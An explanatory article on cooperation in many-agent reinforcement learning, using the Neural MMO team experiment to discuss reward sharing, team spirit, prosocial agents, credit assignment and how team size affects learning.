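# Team formation and cooperation in many-agent reinforcement learning under shared and auxiliary rewards

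## The experiment that raised the question, and the terms needed to read it

In many-agent reinforcement learning, tens to thousands of artificial agents share one environment, usually a simulated game, and each learns from the rewards it receives. Researchers use these games to study how skills, competition and cooperation develop when many agents learn at the same time. Cooperation has been among the harder things to produce. To encourage it, a designer can reward agents for what their team achieves, forbid attacks on teammates and give extra reward for attacks on everyone else.

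Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*, used all of these measures at once, with 128 agents in teams of four. The agents learned to split into pairs and fight other pairs. The researchers gave the experiment one short paragraph and were not impressed by the outcome. The experiment is still a good starting point because anyone building a similar one has to make the same choices about rewards, team size and rules.

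### How an agent learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly receives an observation, the part of the world it can perceive, and picks an action. The environment then changes and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and it is usually a neural network. Learning means adjusting the network's weights (the numbers inside it) so that the policy collects more reward. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, and a reward may arrive long after the action that led to it.

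Training algorithms therefore work with the return, which adds up the rewards from a given moment to the end of the agent's life and usually counts later rewards for less. In the paper that introduced the Neural MMO platform, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Neural MMO*, define it as

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T

where r is the reward at each time step, T is the time of death and γ is a discount factor, which they set to 0.99. In that first version an agent received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive. By 2021 the default was −1 for dying and 0 at every other step. Under this later rule an agent that will die T steps from now has a return of −γᵀ. With a discount factor of 0.99 that comes to about −0.90 for a death ten steps away, −0.37 for a hundred steps and −0.08 for 250. Postponing death is the only way to raise the return. The agent has to discover by trial that finding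 water or keeping away from a stronger neighbour serves that end.

To adjust the policy, the algorithm runs it for many lives and compares the return that followed each action with a learned prediction of that return, called the value function. It then makes actions that did better than predicted more probable and actions that did worse less probable. The 2021 experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm of this kind that limits how much a single update can change the policy. The small network had one layer of 64 units with a memory for earlier observations. Each experiment ran on one graphics card and 32 processor cores for one to five days.

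Other learning agents don't alter this cycle, but they change what there is to learn. A maze keeps the same walls, while a water pool surrounded by other learners may be safe early in training and deadly a day later, once the neighbours have learned to fight. A policy that suited the pool earlier then no longer works. This is called nonstationarity. OpenAI's *Neural MMO*, a plain-language account of the first release, notes that an agent's strategy has to adapt to potentially rapid changes in how the others behave.

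Figures from the 2021 paper show how much this can distort a score. On small maps, neural agents that could only forage lived for 132 time steps on average, while those that could also fight lived for 52. Two hand-written programs showed a similar gap. The foraging program lived for 252 steps and the fighting program for 77, although the fighting program gathered food by the same logic and had the additional ability to fight. Each kind of agent shared its world with copies of itself, so the fighters had to survive among other fighters. Suarez and colleagues point out that average reward can fall while the policies improve.

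In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. Its opponents improve as it does, so no one has to design a series of ever harder opponents. With no reward except the penalty for dying, the 2021 agents first learned to forage, then to fight each other, and finally to pick out passive computer-controlled characters, which don't hit back and drop equipment. The 2021 paper attributes this progression to competitive pressure. However, an agent trained through self-play may never meet a partner or an opponent whose habits differ from its own during training, and this drawback matters more for cooperation.

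Agents trained by self-play often share weights. The baseline agents of 2021 all ran on a single network, which learned from the experience of every agent. A separate network for each agent would be closer to a game among human players, but the 2019 paper notes that the experience needed grows with the number of networks, and in its experiments groups of up to 16 agents share one. Agents with shared weights still act on their own observations and keep their own memory, so one can attack while another a few tiles away gathers food. The Neural MMO papers often use the word "population" for a group of agents with shared weights. More generally, a population is all the agents in one environment, whatever their teams.

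### The world of Neural MMO

Neural MMO takes its name from massively multiplayer online games, in which large numbers of players share a persistent world. Its map is a grid of tiles. Forest tiles hold food, which grows back slowly after agents eat it. Water never runs out, but agents can drink only beside a limited number of pools. Stone tiles block movement, and lava tiles kill agents. At every time step, an agent loses some food and some water. When either runs out, the agent starts to lose health, and it dies if its health reaches zero. An agent with plenty of both recovers health.

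The starting supplies of food and water are configurable, and the defaults changed between versions. In 2019 an agent began with 32 units of each. In *Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2020), an agent starts with 10 of each and loses one of each per step, so it has very little time to find food among a hundred others that need the same tiles.

An agent sees seven tiles in each direction, a 15 by 15 square that covers about 1.4 per cent of the small 128 by 128 maps. Within the square it perceives the terrain and the other agents, including their health, food, water and position. In the 2021 version, an agent could move and attack in each step but had no action for sending a message. Teammates more than seven tiles apart could neither see nor signal to each other.

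An attack has a target and one of three styles, named Melee, Range and Mage. The 2019 rules make the differences between them easy to grasp:

| Style (2019 rules) | Damage | Reach | Further effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melee | 10 | 1 tile | Kills a target at the starting health of 10 |
| Range | 2 | 2 tiles | None |
| Mage | 1 | 3 tiles | Freezes the target for two steps |

Each point of damage also transferred one unit of food and one of water from the victim to the attacker. These numbers may not apply to the team experiment. The version history on Neural MMO's project site lists the 2021 paper under version 1.5.3, and by then the developers had rebalanced the three styles and reworked the combat formulas. Agents still faced the same basic choice: they could forage and avoid danger, or risk their lives in a fight to take another agent's supplies and eliminate a competitor.

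### The 2021 team experiment

In most of the 2021 experiments, agents had no teammates. For the team experiment, Suarez and colleagues placed 128 agents in the world at once, in 32 teams of four whose members shared rewards. They turned on the rules for resources and combat but left out the skill levels that agents raise through practice and the computer-controlled characters that carry armour.

The authors then disabled combat among teammates and added an auxiliary reward for attacking other agents. An auxiliary reward is given for an intermediate behaviour, in addition to the main reward. They write that they had to make both changes "in order to learn anything significant". Evidently the agents had learned little from shared reward alone, though the authors do not describe those runs.

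Under the full setup, the agents learned to split into teams of two and fight other teams of two. Since teammates could not attack each other, the two sides of any fight must have come from different assigned teams. Each team of four probably broke into two pairs of teammates, but the paper does not state that partners always belonged to the same assigned team.

The paper calls the result "not a particularly compelling or sophisticated strategy" and suggests that agents may need further innovations to learn robust and general cooperation. It also says that its methods perform poorly on cooperative tasks, and its abstract lists cooperation among many teams as an open research question. The strategies it hoped for in a longer game were that teams would train their combat skills together, hunt increasingly strong characters for armour, and wear down a rival team by concentrating on the agents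 at its edge. Only the last of these was possible in the team run, because the others depend on parts of the game that the run left out.

The paper does not give the size of the attack bonus, whether an agent earned it for every attempt or only for a hit, or how much of the reward teammates shared. A code sample in the paper mixes an agent's own reward with its team's according to a weight called team spirit, but nothing in the paper links the sample to this experiment. It is also unclear whether an agent could tell its teammates from other agents. In 2019 each agent could see whether a neighbour belonged to its own population, but the 2021 paper mentions around a dozen visible properties and names only some of them.

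The supplement has no entry for the team run, so these gaps remain. It covers the general training settings, an experiment on population size, a measure of computing efficiency and the network design. Some of the general settings, such as the learning rate of 0.00005, presumably applied to the team run too.

The paper gives just as little detail about its results. For the team run, it does not report lifetimes, the number of kills, how often pairs formed or how long they lasted. It also does not explain how pairs were identified or give the number of random seeds (separate training runs from different random starting points). Learning of this kind can settle on different strategies in different runs, so a reader cannot tell whether pairs were the usual outcome or happened only once.

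The paper also reports no ablation, meaning a rerun with one ingredient removed. Separating the effects of the ban on attacking teammates and the attack bonus would take four runs: with neither, with only the ban, with only the bonus, and with both. The paper describes the outcome of the last and says in general terms that the agents needed the additions, but one of them may account for nearly all of the effect. A fifth run, with both additions but individual rewards, would have shown whether the shared reward contributed to the pairs. The paper reports how the agents behaved, but the experiment does not measure the effect of any single design choice.

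The 2021 experiment is also dated, and its pairs do not show what agents can do now. *Neural MMO 2.0* (2023) lets users set objectives and rewards for whole teams. *Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents* (2024) describes an extension that also marks in each observation which agents belong to which team. Suarez's doctoral thesis, *Neural MMO* (2024), reports agents with coherent long-term strategies, both from his own experiments and from a series of public competitions.

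### Four meanings of "cooperation"

Whether the 2021 agents cooperated depends on which definition of cooperation is used, and this field has at least four. To illustrate them, suppose a pool lies next to a strip of forest that has enough food for a few agents. Agents A, B, C and D are thirsty and close by, and agents E and F are approaching from the other side.

Suppose first that the designer puts A, B, C and D in one team and gives them a shared reward. A and B stand between the pool and the newcomers and attack, while C and D eat and drink behind them. When A runs low on water, C takes its place. This is coordination inside an assigned team, because each agent's action depends on what its teammates are doing. A would behave differently if C were not there. Four agents that drink from the same pool without hurting each other have not shown coordination, since a ban on attacking teammates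 would produce the same behavior without any learning.

In the same example without teams, each agent earns only its own reward. A and E meet at the pool, where either could kill the other for its supplies. They leave each other alone, drive F off together, and move on side by side when the food is gone. This is team formation, because the agents have chosen partners and stayed with them although no designer fixed the grouping. Two agents may also walk together because both are heading for the nearest forest, so an observer would want to check that A treats E differently from an equally healthy stranger on the same tile. In the 2021 experiment, the designers fixed the teams of four, so these teams are not evidence of partner choice. The designers did not prescribe the pairs within them, so if the agents formed teams in this sense at all, they did so as pairs.

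Suppose the original team of four is back together and plays many games. A and B always arrive together, attack E and F, and leave. C and D do the same at another pool. When a third team attacks C and D, A and B can see it but keep drinking. This pattern may earn a decent reward. It is a stable subgroup strategy, meaning that a few agents act together in a lasting way, with no sign that they would do so with others or under other conditions. Of the four meanings, this one best fits the published description of the 2021 agents. However, that description does not include how long the pairs lasted, so calling the strategy "stable" is partly an assumption.

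General cooperation requires much more, because A must still divide the work sensibly with whichever agent is next to it when the conditions change. For example, B might be replaced by an agent that was trained in a separate run and learned to approach enemies from a different side. The map might also hold 500 agents instead of 128, with the food moved to the far side of open ground and new opponents that attack in fours. Watching A and B under their training conditions can't establish that A's cooperation is general, because a habit that works only between the two of them would look the same.

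The 2021 team run included no test of this kind, so it is unknown how a paired agent would have treated an unfamiliar partner. The researchers evaluated agents among copies of themselves, a method they recommend for studying emergent behaviour in large populations but consider less suitable for judging how good a policy is.

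## Choosing how much reward agents share

A designer who puts agents in teams must also decide how much of one agent's reward the others receive. With a "shared reward", an agent might receive its team's average, its team's total, or mostly its own reward plus a small part of everyone else's. Depending on the rule, the same agent may have good reason to risk dying to help a teammate, or no reason at all.

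### The main formulas

Let rᵢ be the reward that agent i earns by itself, and n the number of agents in its team. The last column of the table applies each rule to a rescue, in which an agent raises its own risk of dying by p and lowers a teammate's by q. An agent that dies loses 1 point, as under Neural MMO's default reward in 2021.

| Rule | Reward that agent i receives | When a rescue pays |
|---|---|---|
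| Own reward only | rᵢ | Never |
| Team average | (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n | q > p |
| Team sum | r₁ + … + rₙ | q > p |
| Best member's result | the largest of r₁, …, rₙ | Only if it improves the best result |
| Team spirit | (1 − a) × own reward + a × team average | q/p > 1 + n(1 − a)/a |
| Matrix of weights | wᵢ₁r₁ + wᵢ₂r₂ + … over all agents | q/p > wᵢᵢ/wᵢⱼ |

The average and the sum favour the same choices when either is an agent's only reward, because the sum is n times the average. They can favour different choices once the designer mixes either with the agent's own reward. If the sum replaces the average in the team-spirit formula, a rescue increases the rescuer's mixed reward when q/p exceeds 1/a, regardless of team size. In a team of four with a = 0.5, the threshold is 2 with the sum and 5 with the average.

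Rewarding everyone for the best member's result suits a search in which one success is enough, but it works badly for survival. As long as one member of a Neural MMO team stays alive, the best result in each step is 0, so the team loses no reward when the other three die. The rule also encourages free-riding, where an agent collects a shared reward while leaving the effort or risk to teammates.

With fixed weights, the matrix can reproduce every other rule in the table except the best-member rule. Each entry wᵢⱼ sets how much agent i values agent j's reward. If each agent values only its own reward, wᵢᵢ is 1 and every other weight is 0. Under team spirit, an agent weights its own reward by (1 − a) + a/n and each teammate's by a/n. A negative weight would make an agent gain from another's loss. A designer can also redraw the weights at random in each game, so that agents are unsure whose rewards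 the others value.

### What a rescue is worth in Neural MMO

In the team-spirit code sample by Suarez and colleagues, the individual part of the reward is the default penalty of 1 for dying. The team part is minus the fraction of the team that is dead. Team spirit is the weight a in the table.

Suppose that agent A could step between its teammate B and an attacker. The extra risk costs A an expected (1 − a)p through the individual part and ap/n through the team part, because A's death counts as a team loss too. The lower risk to B brings A aq/n. The rescue therefore pays if

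aq/n > (1 − a)p + ap/n, or q/p > 1 + n(1 − a)/a.

For a team of four, the threshold is 1 at a = 1, 5 at a = 0.5 and 13 at a = 0.25. If stepping in adds 2 percentage points to A's risk of dying, B's risk must fall by more than 2, 10 or 26 points respectively. At a = 0.5, A's reward gives its own life five times the weight of a teammate's, because the team half of the reward is divided among all four agents, including A. In a team of eight, the same setting would give a ratio of 9.

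This calculation counts each death once and leaves out any later benefit to A from having B alive, such as help in the next fight, which would make a rescue more attractive. The code sample does not show whether the list of dead agents is cleared after every step. If old deaths stayed on the list, a survivor would be penalized for the same dead teammate at every step. With a = 0.5 and one teammate dead, it would lose 0.125 per step. If it died, it would lose 0.75 once and, assuming that dead agents receive no further reward, the repeated penalties would end. After six steps, a survivor would have lost as much as it would by dying. Anyone who adapts the sample should check this before training, since the mistake would give agents an incentive to die after a teammate does.

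### Raising team spirit during training

A comment in the Neural MMO code credits the idea to OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight each other. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the same formula. OpenAI's researchers ultimately wanted a team spirit of 1, because the whole team wins or loses a match.

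Early in training, the agents mostly pursued their own rewards and took kills from each other. As OpenAI turned up team spirit, they began to fight as a group and save one another. OpenAI waited to raise it because of credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each agent's action contributed to a team reward. When five heroes act at once and share the same reward, one that did something useful gets the same signal as one that wandered off. An agent rewarded for its own actions can learn basic skills from a clearer signal, and the designer can then make more of its reward depend on the team.

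OpenAI similarly raised the discount factor from 0.998 to 0.9997 in one training run, which lengthened the half-life of future rewards from 46 seconds to five minutes.

Raising team spirit also shrinks individual rewards relative to team rewards. In OpenAI Five, some rewards went only to the hero that acted, while others, including the 5 points for winning, went to every hero on the team. At a team spirit of 1, a hero keeps only a fifth of a point from a 1-point individual reward but still gets a full point from a 1-point team reward. A designer who copies the schedule without adjusting for this may mistake the gradual shift for better teamwork.

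OpenAI Five beat professional players, but its victories do not show how much team spirit contributed, because the system also had carefully designed rewards and far more computing power than most research groups have. The main argument for raising team spirit slowly is the reasoning about credit assignment, which also applies to Neural MMO.

### Prosocial agents in stag hunts

In some games, agents fail to cooperate even though cooperation would benefit each of them. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two players choose between hunting a stag and foraging for mushrooms. Suppose a joint hunt brings each player a reward of 2, foraging always brings 1, and a player who hunts alone loses 2. If both hunt, neither gains by switching. The same is true if both forage, so learning agents can get stuck foraging, which is the worse outcome for both.

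An agent that maximizes only its own reward and expects its partner to hunt with probability x earns an average of 2x − 2(1 − x) points from hunting. Foraging earns 1 point, so hunting is better only if x is above 3/4. Early in training, an agent has little reason to expect so high a probability, so it forages. Its partner learns from this to hunt less often, and soon neither hunts.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied prosocial agents, which receive (1 − α) times their own reward plus α times their partner's. At α = 0.5, the two rewards count equally, as they do with a team spirit of 1 in a team of two. In the example, such an agent accounts for the loss it causes its partner by not hunting, so it prefers hunting when x is above 3/8, half the previous threshold.

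Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that making either player more prosocial widens the range of initial beliefs from which learning leads both players to hunt together. In their two-player experiments, making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, because that agent's willingness to hunt made hunting safer for its selfish partner. Prosociality made good outcomes more likely but did not guarantee them.

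The results were less encouraging with five players. Making one agent prosocial greatly improved the group's chances of success when the other four played only with that agent, but had little influence when everyone played with everyone. In another game, each player chose an effort from 0 to 5, and the lowest effort determined the benefit to all. The group coordinated poorly even with five prosocial agents and a large benefit. The researchers used the average of everyone's reward for this game rather than the sum, noting that with a sum over many players, an agent would in effect ignore its own reward.

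The effect of making one agent prosocial also depended on the game. On a 5 by 5 grid, two agents could collect plants worth 1 point or step onto a stag together for 5 points each. The stag moved towards the nearest agent. While the agents were still moving randomly early in training, the one being chased usually met the stag alone and learned to avoid it, so making one agent prosocial helped little. In another grid game, agents could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured and brought 2 points to both. In that game, one patient agent made it easy for its partner to learn to wait.

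A fight in Neural MMO can resemble a stag hunt, since two agents may defeat an enemy that would kill either of them alone. Sharing reward could help while neither agent can count on the other to join. However, Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that in other kinds of games, a selfish partner may exploit a prosocial agent. They add that sharing slows learning when agents have little effect on each other, because it makes their rewards noisier.

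### When full sharing earns less

Results from OpenAI Five and the two-player stag hunts suggest that sharing more reward leads to better cooperation. But in several other experiments, agents did better as a group when they kept some individual reward or shared only with a small team.

Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained four predators to surround one prey on a 10 by 10 grid. The predators received a shared reward of 1 if they caught the prey within 100 steps and −1 if they failed. Each predator also received an individual reward for hunting in a way it preferred, and a weight between 0 and 1 set how much the shared task counted. The researchers tried 23 combinations of preferences with many different weights, then searched automatically for the best weights. After 34 trials, the search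 had found shared-task weights of 0.15, 0.09, 0.19 and 0.35. Predators with these weights took 17.68 steps on average to catch the prey, less than half as many as the strongest baseline.

In another task, four agents each played a note, and the notes had to form a valid chord. Only 48 of the 20,736 possible combinations are valid. The best weights on the shared task were 0.98, 0.69, 0.95 and 0.49, and agents trained with them scored more than three times as high as agents trained on the shared reward alone.

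The researchers derived the individual reward in these experiments from existing policies, not from the agent's own payoff. Three of the four hunting policies could already catch the prey, so the reward gave the predators useful guidance. The experiments of Durugkar and colleagues therefore do not show that selfishness in the usual sense helps, although *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, a 2021 paper, cites the study when it proposes mixing selfish and social rewards. Their theory predicts only that preferences need not prevent the best shared result. If an agent gains 1 point by following its preference but lowers the task reward by 3 points, a weight above 1/4 on the task is enough to stop it from doing so. The theory does not explain why preferences improved the result, and the researchers leave this question open.

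More direct evidence comes from Cleanup, a mixed-motive game, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Six agents are placed near a river and an apple orchard. Eating an apple earns 1 point. Apples grow only if an agent removes waste from the river, which earns no reward. Each agent therefore earns more by picking apples while others clean.

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, gave each agent its team's average reward and compared different ways of dividing the six agents into teams. They trained each version eight times. Agents without teammates cleaned too little, so few apples grew. Two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more than one team of six. In the single large team, four agents usually cleaned and two picked apples. With smaller teams, the six agents tended to settle on two cleaners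 and four pickers, which kept the river clean enough and left more agents to harvest. When there were three teams of two, this meant that one team had no cleaner and relied on the other two teams to clean.

The same researchers then varied how much each agent cared about itself, its team and everyone. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, call these three weights a credo. An agent receives

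ψ × own reward + φ × team average + ω × population average,

where the weights add up to 1. With ω = 0 this is the team-spirit formula. The researchers tested all 21 combinations in steps of 0.2, again with six agents, now always in three teams of two, and eight runs per combination.

| Self | Team | Everyone | Average reward per agent in Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |
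| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |

Letting each agent keep a fifth of its own reward, instead of sharing all of it, raised the reward by a third. Under full sharing, the two pickers collected over 700 apples each, and the four cleaners received so much from them that they had little incentive to start picking. When agents kept a fifth, two of the cleaners moved to the orchard. In the run shown in the paper, the four pickers then collected about 600 apples each. That would average 400 across all six agents, well above the reported 305.5, so other runs were presumably less successful.

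Choosing the best of 21 settings tends to exaggerate its advantage, because some settings do well by luck. But four of the five best combinations gave the team a weight of at least 0.6 and the agent itself no more than 0.2, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The authors suspect that credit assignment becomes harder as more agents share a reward, which may also help explain why larger teams can learn worse. These results come from an environment with six agents and a task that needs about two of them, so a weight of 0.2 is a value to try in Neural MMO rather than a recommended setting.

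### Agents outside the team

A team reward gives zero weight to the rewards of agents outside the team, so an agent has no reason to spare outsiders. In Neural MMO, killing an outsider removes a competitor for food and water, and the only downside for the attacker's team is the danger of the fight.

More sharing can make such an attack more attractive. Suppose that attacking a nearby outsider raises A's risk of dying by 1 percentage point and lowers the risk of each of its three teammates by 1 point. The teammates' combined reduction in risk is then three times A's increase. A stays out of the fight at a = 0.5, where the threshold is 5, but attacks at a = 1, where the threshold is 1. The outsider's death does not enter either calculation. A designer who raises team spirit to encourage rescues may therefore also cause more fighting between teams.

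Experiments with the prisoner's dilemma show both hostile and friendly behaviour towards outsiders. A cooperating agent gives up a reward of c so that its partner gains a larger reward, b. In their study of teams, Radke and colleagues had 30 agents play the game with random partners for a million episodes, and repeated each experiment five times. By their analysis, an agent that does not know its partner's team has an incentive to cooperate when the probability v of meeting a teammate is at least 2c/(b + c). When c is 1, this threshold is 2/3 for b = 2 and 1/3 for b = 5. With five teams, v is only 1/5, so agents had an incentive to defect in both cases.

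Agents in five teams of six quickly learned to cooperate with teammates. With a benefit of 2 they defected against outsiders, but with a benefit of 5 they cooperated with them too. This is surprising because the agents could see which team a partner belonged to, and their own team would have earned more if they had cooperated only with teammates. In the credo paper, Radke and colleagues suggest that the rewards from encounters with teammates pushed the agents towards cooperation in general. They had tested 25 agents in five teams under nine combinations of cost and pairing. Agents that valued only their team learned to cooperate in five of the nine, although cooperation was in the agents' interest in at most one.

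Kindness to outsiders in these experiments was a by-product of how the agents learned, and a designer can't rely on it in a game where outsiders are dangerous. Sharing reward across the whole population would give agents an actual incentive to be kind, but the incentive is weak in a large population. With 128 agents in teams of four, and weights of 0.8 on the team average and 0.2 on the population average, an agent gives its own reward a weight of about 0.2016 and an outsider's about 0.0016. It would still gain from an action certain to kill an outsider if that action lowered its own risk of death by one percentage point.

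### Weights that differ between agents

Agents can also share reward beyond their team. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) gives each agent a string of artificial genes. Each agent receives its own reward plus h times the reward of every other agent, where h is the proportion of genes that match between the two. Agents with the genes 1111 and 1110, for example, have h = 3/4. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is worthwhile when hb > c, where b is the other agent's gain and c is the cooperator's loss. This is Hamilton's rule from biology, which predicts when animals will help their relatives. Under this reward, a Neural MMO rescue would be worthwhile when q/p is greater than 1/h, which is 4/3 when h = 3/4.

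One experiment tested the reward with 64 agents, one for each combination of six genes with two variants each. The agents could recognise individual opponents but not see their genes. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them exceeded c/b, as the rule predicts, and without the relatedness reward they all defected. In another experiment, agents could not recognise opponents and used one strategy for all of them. Eight groups of eight identical agents played on a network, and cooperation was more common when most connections were within groups.

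In these experiments, agents chose directly between cooperating and defecting, and each choice affected only the immediate reward. The results confirm that simple learners follow their incentives. They do not show whether agents that have to find food and survive fights would learn how to help a relative. Rosseau and colleagues plan to test this in Neural MMO, where they expect relationships that fixed teams do not allow. For example, agent A might share 60 per cent of its genes with both B and C, while B and C share only 20 per cent with each other. If food became scarce, B and C might fight while A remained on good terms with both.

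The choice of genes also determines how agents treat strangers. With two variants per gene, two random gene strings match at half their positions on average. In the population of 64, each agent had exactly one opponent with no genes in common. A designer who wants clear rivalries would need more variants or groups deliberately given different genes.

In the credo experiments, every agent had the same weights. *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023) extends the idea to credos that adjust during learning. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explores individual weights in a related problem, where the designer sets how the team should balance several objectives and each agent learns its own balance according to how well that balance serves the team. These weights apply to objectives, not to other agents' rewards, so the work is only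 indirectly relevant to how much reward teammates should share.

*Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example of why individual weights can matter. Two agents each choose a number, and the team does best when the numbers are a certain distance apart and centred on zero. Two additional objectives pull the agents towards +1 and −1. If both agents must give these objectives the same weights as each other, the best team return is −25/16, or about −1.56. Suitable individual weights raise it to −1.5. If the agents swap those weights, the return falls to −1.75, which is worse than with the best common weights.

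## Choosing team size and crediting each agent's contribution

In the Cleanup experiments, six agents earned less as one team than when split into smaller teams, and the suspected cause was difficulty with credit assignment. Credit assignment gets harder as a team grows because more of each agent's shared reward depends on what its teammates did.

### Why larger teams need more experience

Suppose that n agents each receive their team's average reward, and that their individual rewards vary independently with standard deviation σ (the typical distance from the mean). Agent A tries an action that raises its own expected reward by d. The team average rises by only d/n. Luck moves the average by about σ/√n, because the good and bad luck of independent agents partly cancels out. The ratio of effect to noise is therefore

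(d/n) ÷ (σ/√n) = d/(σ√n).

Averaging over m games divides the noise by √m. To get as clear a signal as an agent without teammates, A needs n times as many games, which means 4 times as many in a team of four and 128 times as many in a team of 128. With d = 0.2 and σ = 1, the numbers are:

| Team size | Effect on the average | Noise in one game | Games until noise equals effect |
|---|---|---|---|
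| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 25 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 128 | 0.0016 | 0.088 | 3,200 |

Paying the team's sum instead of its average doesn't help, because it multiplies both the effect and the noise by n.

This result assumes that teammates' outcomes are independent. If teammates tend to survive or die together, averaging their rewards removes less of the noise. If they always share the same outcome, the noise stays at σ and the number of games needed grows with n², which is 16 times as many for a team of four. An action that also protects teammates changes the average by more than d/n, so it is easier to detect.

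Sharing one network among all agents, as Neural MMO's baseline did, helps with the noise that a shared reward adds. The network learns from n agents in every game, and in the simple case this extra experience offsets the noise. But the same network would still learn roughly n times faster from individual rewards.

No algorithm can avoid this growth if it receives only the global reward. Bagnell and Ng proved this in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, using a game in which each agent has two actions, one worth 1 point and the other 0. The global reward is the average of the n agents' rewards, so it can take only n + 1 values, and m trials can produce at most (n + 1)ᵐ different histories. Any of 2ⁿ combinations of actions could be the right one, and a learner with too few trials cannot tell most of them apart. The number of trials needed therefore grows roughly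 in proportion to n. If the agents' individual rewards are available, it need only grow with the logarithm of n, provided that each agent directly influences few others and the agents explore well.

Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured the noise in an agent's learning signal in a game where agents choose among resources and share a penalty for congestion. The signal's variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500.

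### How teammates can make learning easier

*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) explains why a few teammates can help an agent learn despite the noise they add. It describes a world with two places, a switch and a reward site. Visiting the switch earns nothing but makes a reward of r available at the site. After agents collect the reward, one of them has to visit the switch again.

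An agent without teammates receives 0 at the switch and may not discover that the visit was useful. In a team that shares its average reward, the agent receives at least r/n if a teammate is collecting at that moment. If each teammate is away from the site with probability ζ, the chance that at least one is there is

1 − ζⁿ⁻¹.

With ζ = 0.75, the chance is 25 per cent in a team of two, 58 per cent in a team of four and 90 per cent in a team of nine. The first theorem generalises this case by showing that there are environments in which a larger team makes a reward more likely to follow a useful but unrewarded action. It assumes that agents start with random policies and explore everything, that any agent can collect rewards during the game, and that the useful action by itself gives the lowest possible reward.

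This does not prove that agents learn what the switch does, because an agent standing somewhere useless also receives its teammate's reward. To prefer the switch, the agent must learn that rewards come more often after visits to the switch, which is again the credit assignment problem.

The second theorem shows that as the team size n grows, the team's average reward approaches the mean reward of a single agent, whatever any one agent does. Radke and colleagues conclude that the reward eventually carries too little information to learn from. They assume equal sharing, identical reward functions, policies that stay fixed during the calculation, and rewards that behave like independent random draws.

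The proof gives the variance of the average as σ²/√n, but for independent rewards it is σ²/n. Both fall to zero as the team grows, so the direction of the result doesn't change. A more serious problem is that the proof infers vanishing information from vanishing variance. Multiplying the average by n would restore the variance without giving an agent any more information about its own action. The proof also relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, falling to zero. But if individual rewards are 0 or 1, entropy rises with team size because the average has more possible values. The part of the uncertainty that one agent's action explains does shrink, so the noise calculation is a safer basis for the same practical conclusion.

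Together, the theorems suggest that an intermediate team size is best. The paper gives no way to calculate that size for a given environment, so a designer has to find it by experiment.

### What happened when the teams grew

Radke and colleagues tested team size in four environments. In three of them, they trained one team at a time, without rivals. The agents were independent learners, so each learned from its own observations and treated the others as part of the environment.

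The simplest environment, 4-States, consists of the switch, the reward site and two useless places. Agents without teammates achieved 25.2 per cent of the best possible reward, and teams of two achieved 66.5 per cent. The pairs did about as well as could be expected, since exploration and unreliable movement kept agents from making the best move about a third of the time. In larger teams, the agents' estimates of their different actions became more similar, and too many agents went to the switch and too few to the reward site.

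In Cleanup, teams of two and four earned the highest average reward. Half of each team cleaned the river and half picked apples. In the team of four, the two cleaners also divided the river between them. A team of three did slightly worse because two of its agents cleaned and only one picked. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them worked on the same stretch of river, which produced few extra apples.

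The Neural MMO test was much gentler than the 2021 team experiment. The researchers removed death by starvation, let teammates share food and water, and placed the lakes and forests far apart. An agent earned reward when the lower of its two supplies increased. Without teammates, agents stayed in the barren centre and earned nothing. Teams of two to four did best, with some members gathering food and others water. In teams of five and nine, agents began to crowd into the same areas and get in each other's way. The researchers suspect that the best team size depends on the number of resources and harvesting tasks.

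Crowding complicates these results because adding agents to a map with a fixed number of apples can lower the average reward even if every agent learns perfectly. The earlier Cleanup comparison avoids this problem because it always used six agents and changed only how they were grouped, and smaller teams still did better.

Results from a prisoner's dilemma with multiple teams support the same conclusion. Agents with a single teammate learned to cooperate, even though 97 per cent of their encounters were with agents outside their team. Agents in teams of 30 behaved almost at random.

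For a new environment, the number of distinct jobs is a reasonable first guess at team size. A designer can then compare smaller and larger teams while keeping population and resources constant. None of these tests involved teams of four fighting 31 rival teams, so they do not show whether four was a good choice in 2021.

### Free-riding is a different failure

An agent may be idle because it cannot detect that its help matters, or because it gains by leaving the work to others. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, but more training data helps only in the first.

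Suppose that an agent that joins a hunt adds 6 points to the team's catch but loses 2 points itself. The team shares the catch equally, but not the loss. In a team of two, the agent gains 3 points from the catch and loses 2, so it does better by joining. In a team of four, it gains only 1.5 points and still loses 2, so it would free-ride even with a perfect estimate of its contribution. If the team of n agents shared the loss equally too, joining would raise everyone's reward by (6 − 2)/n, and the incentive to stay away would disappear.

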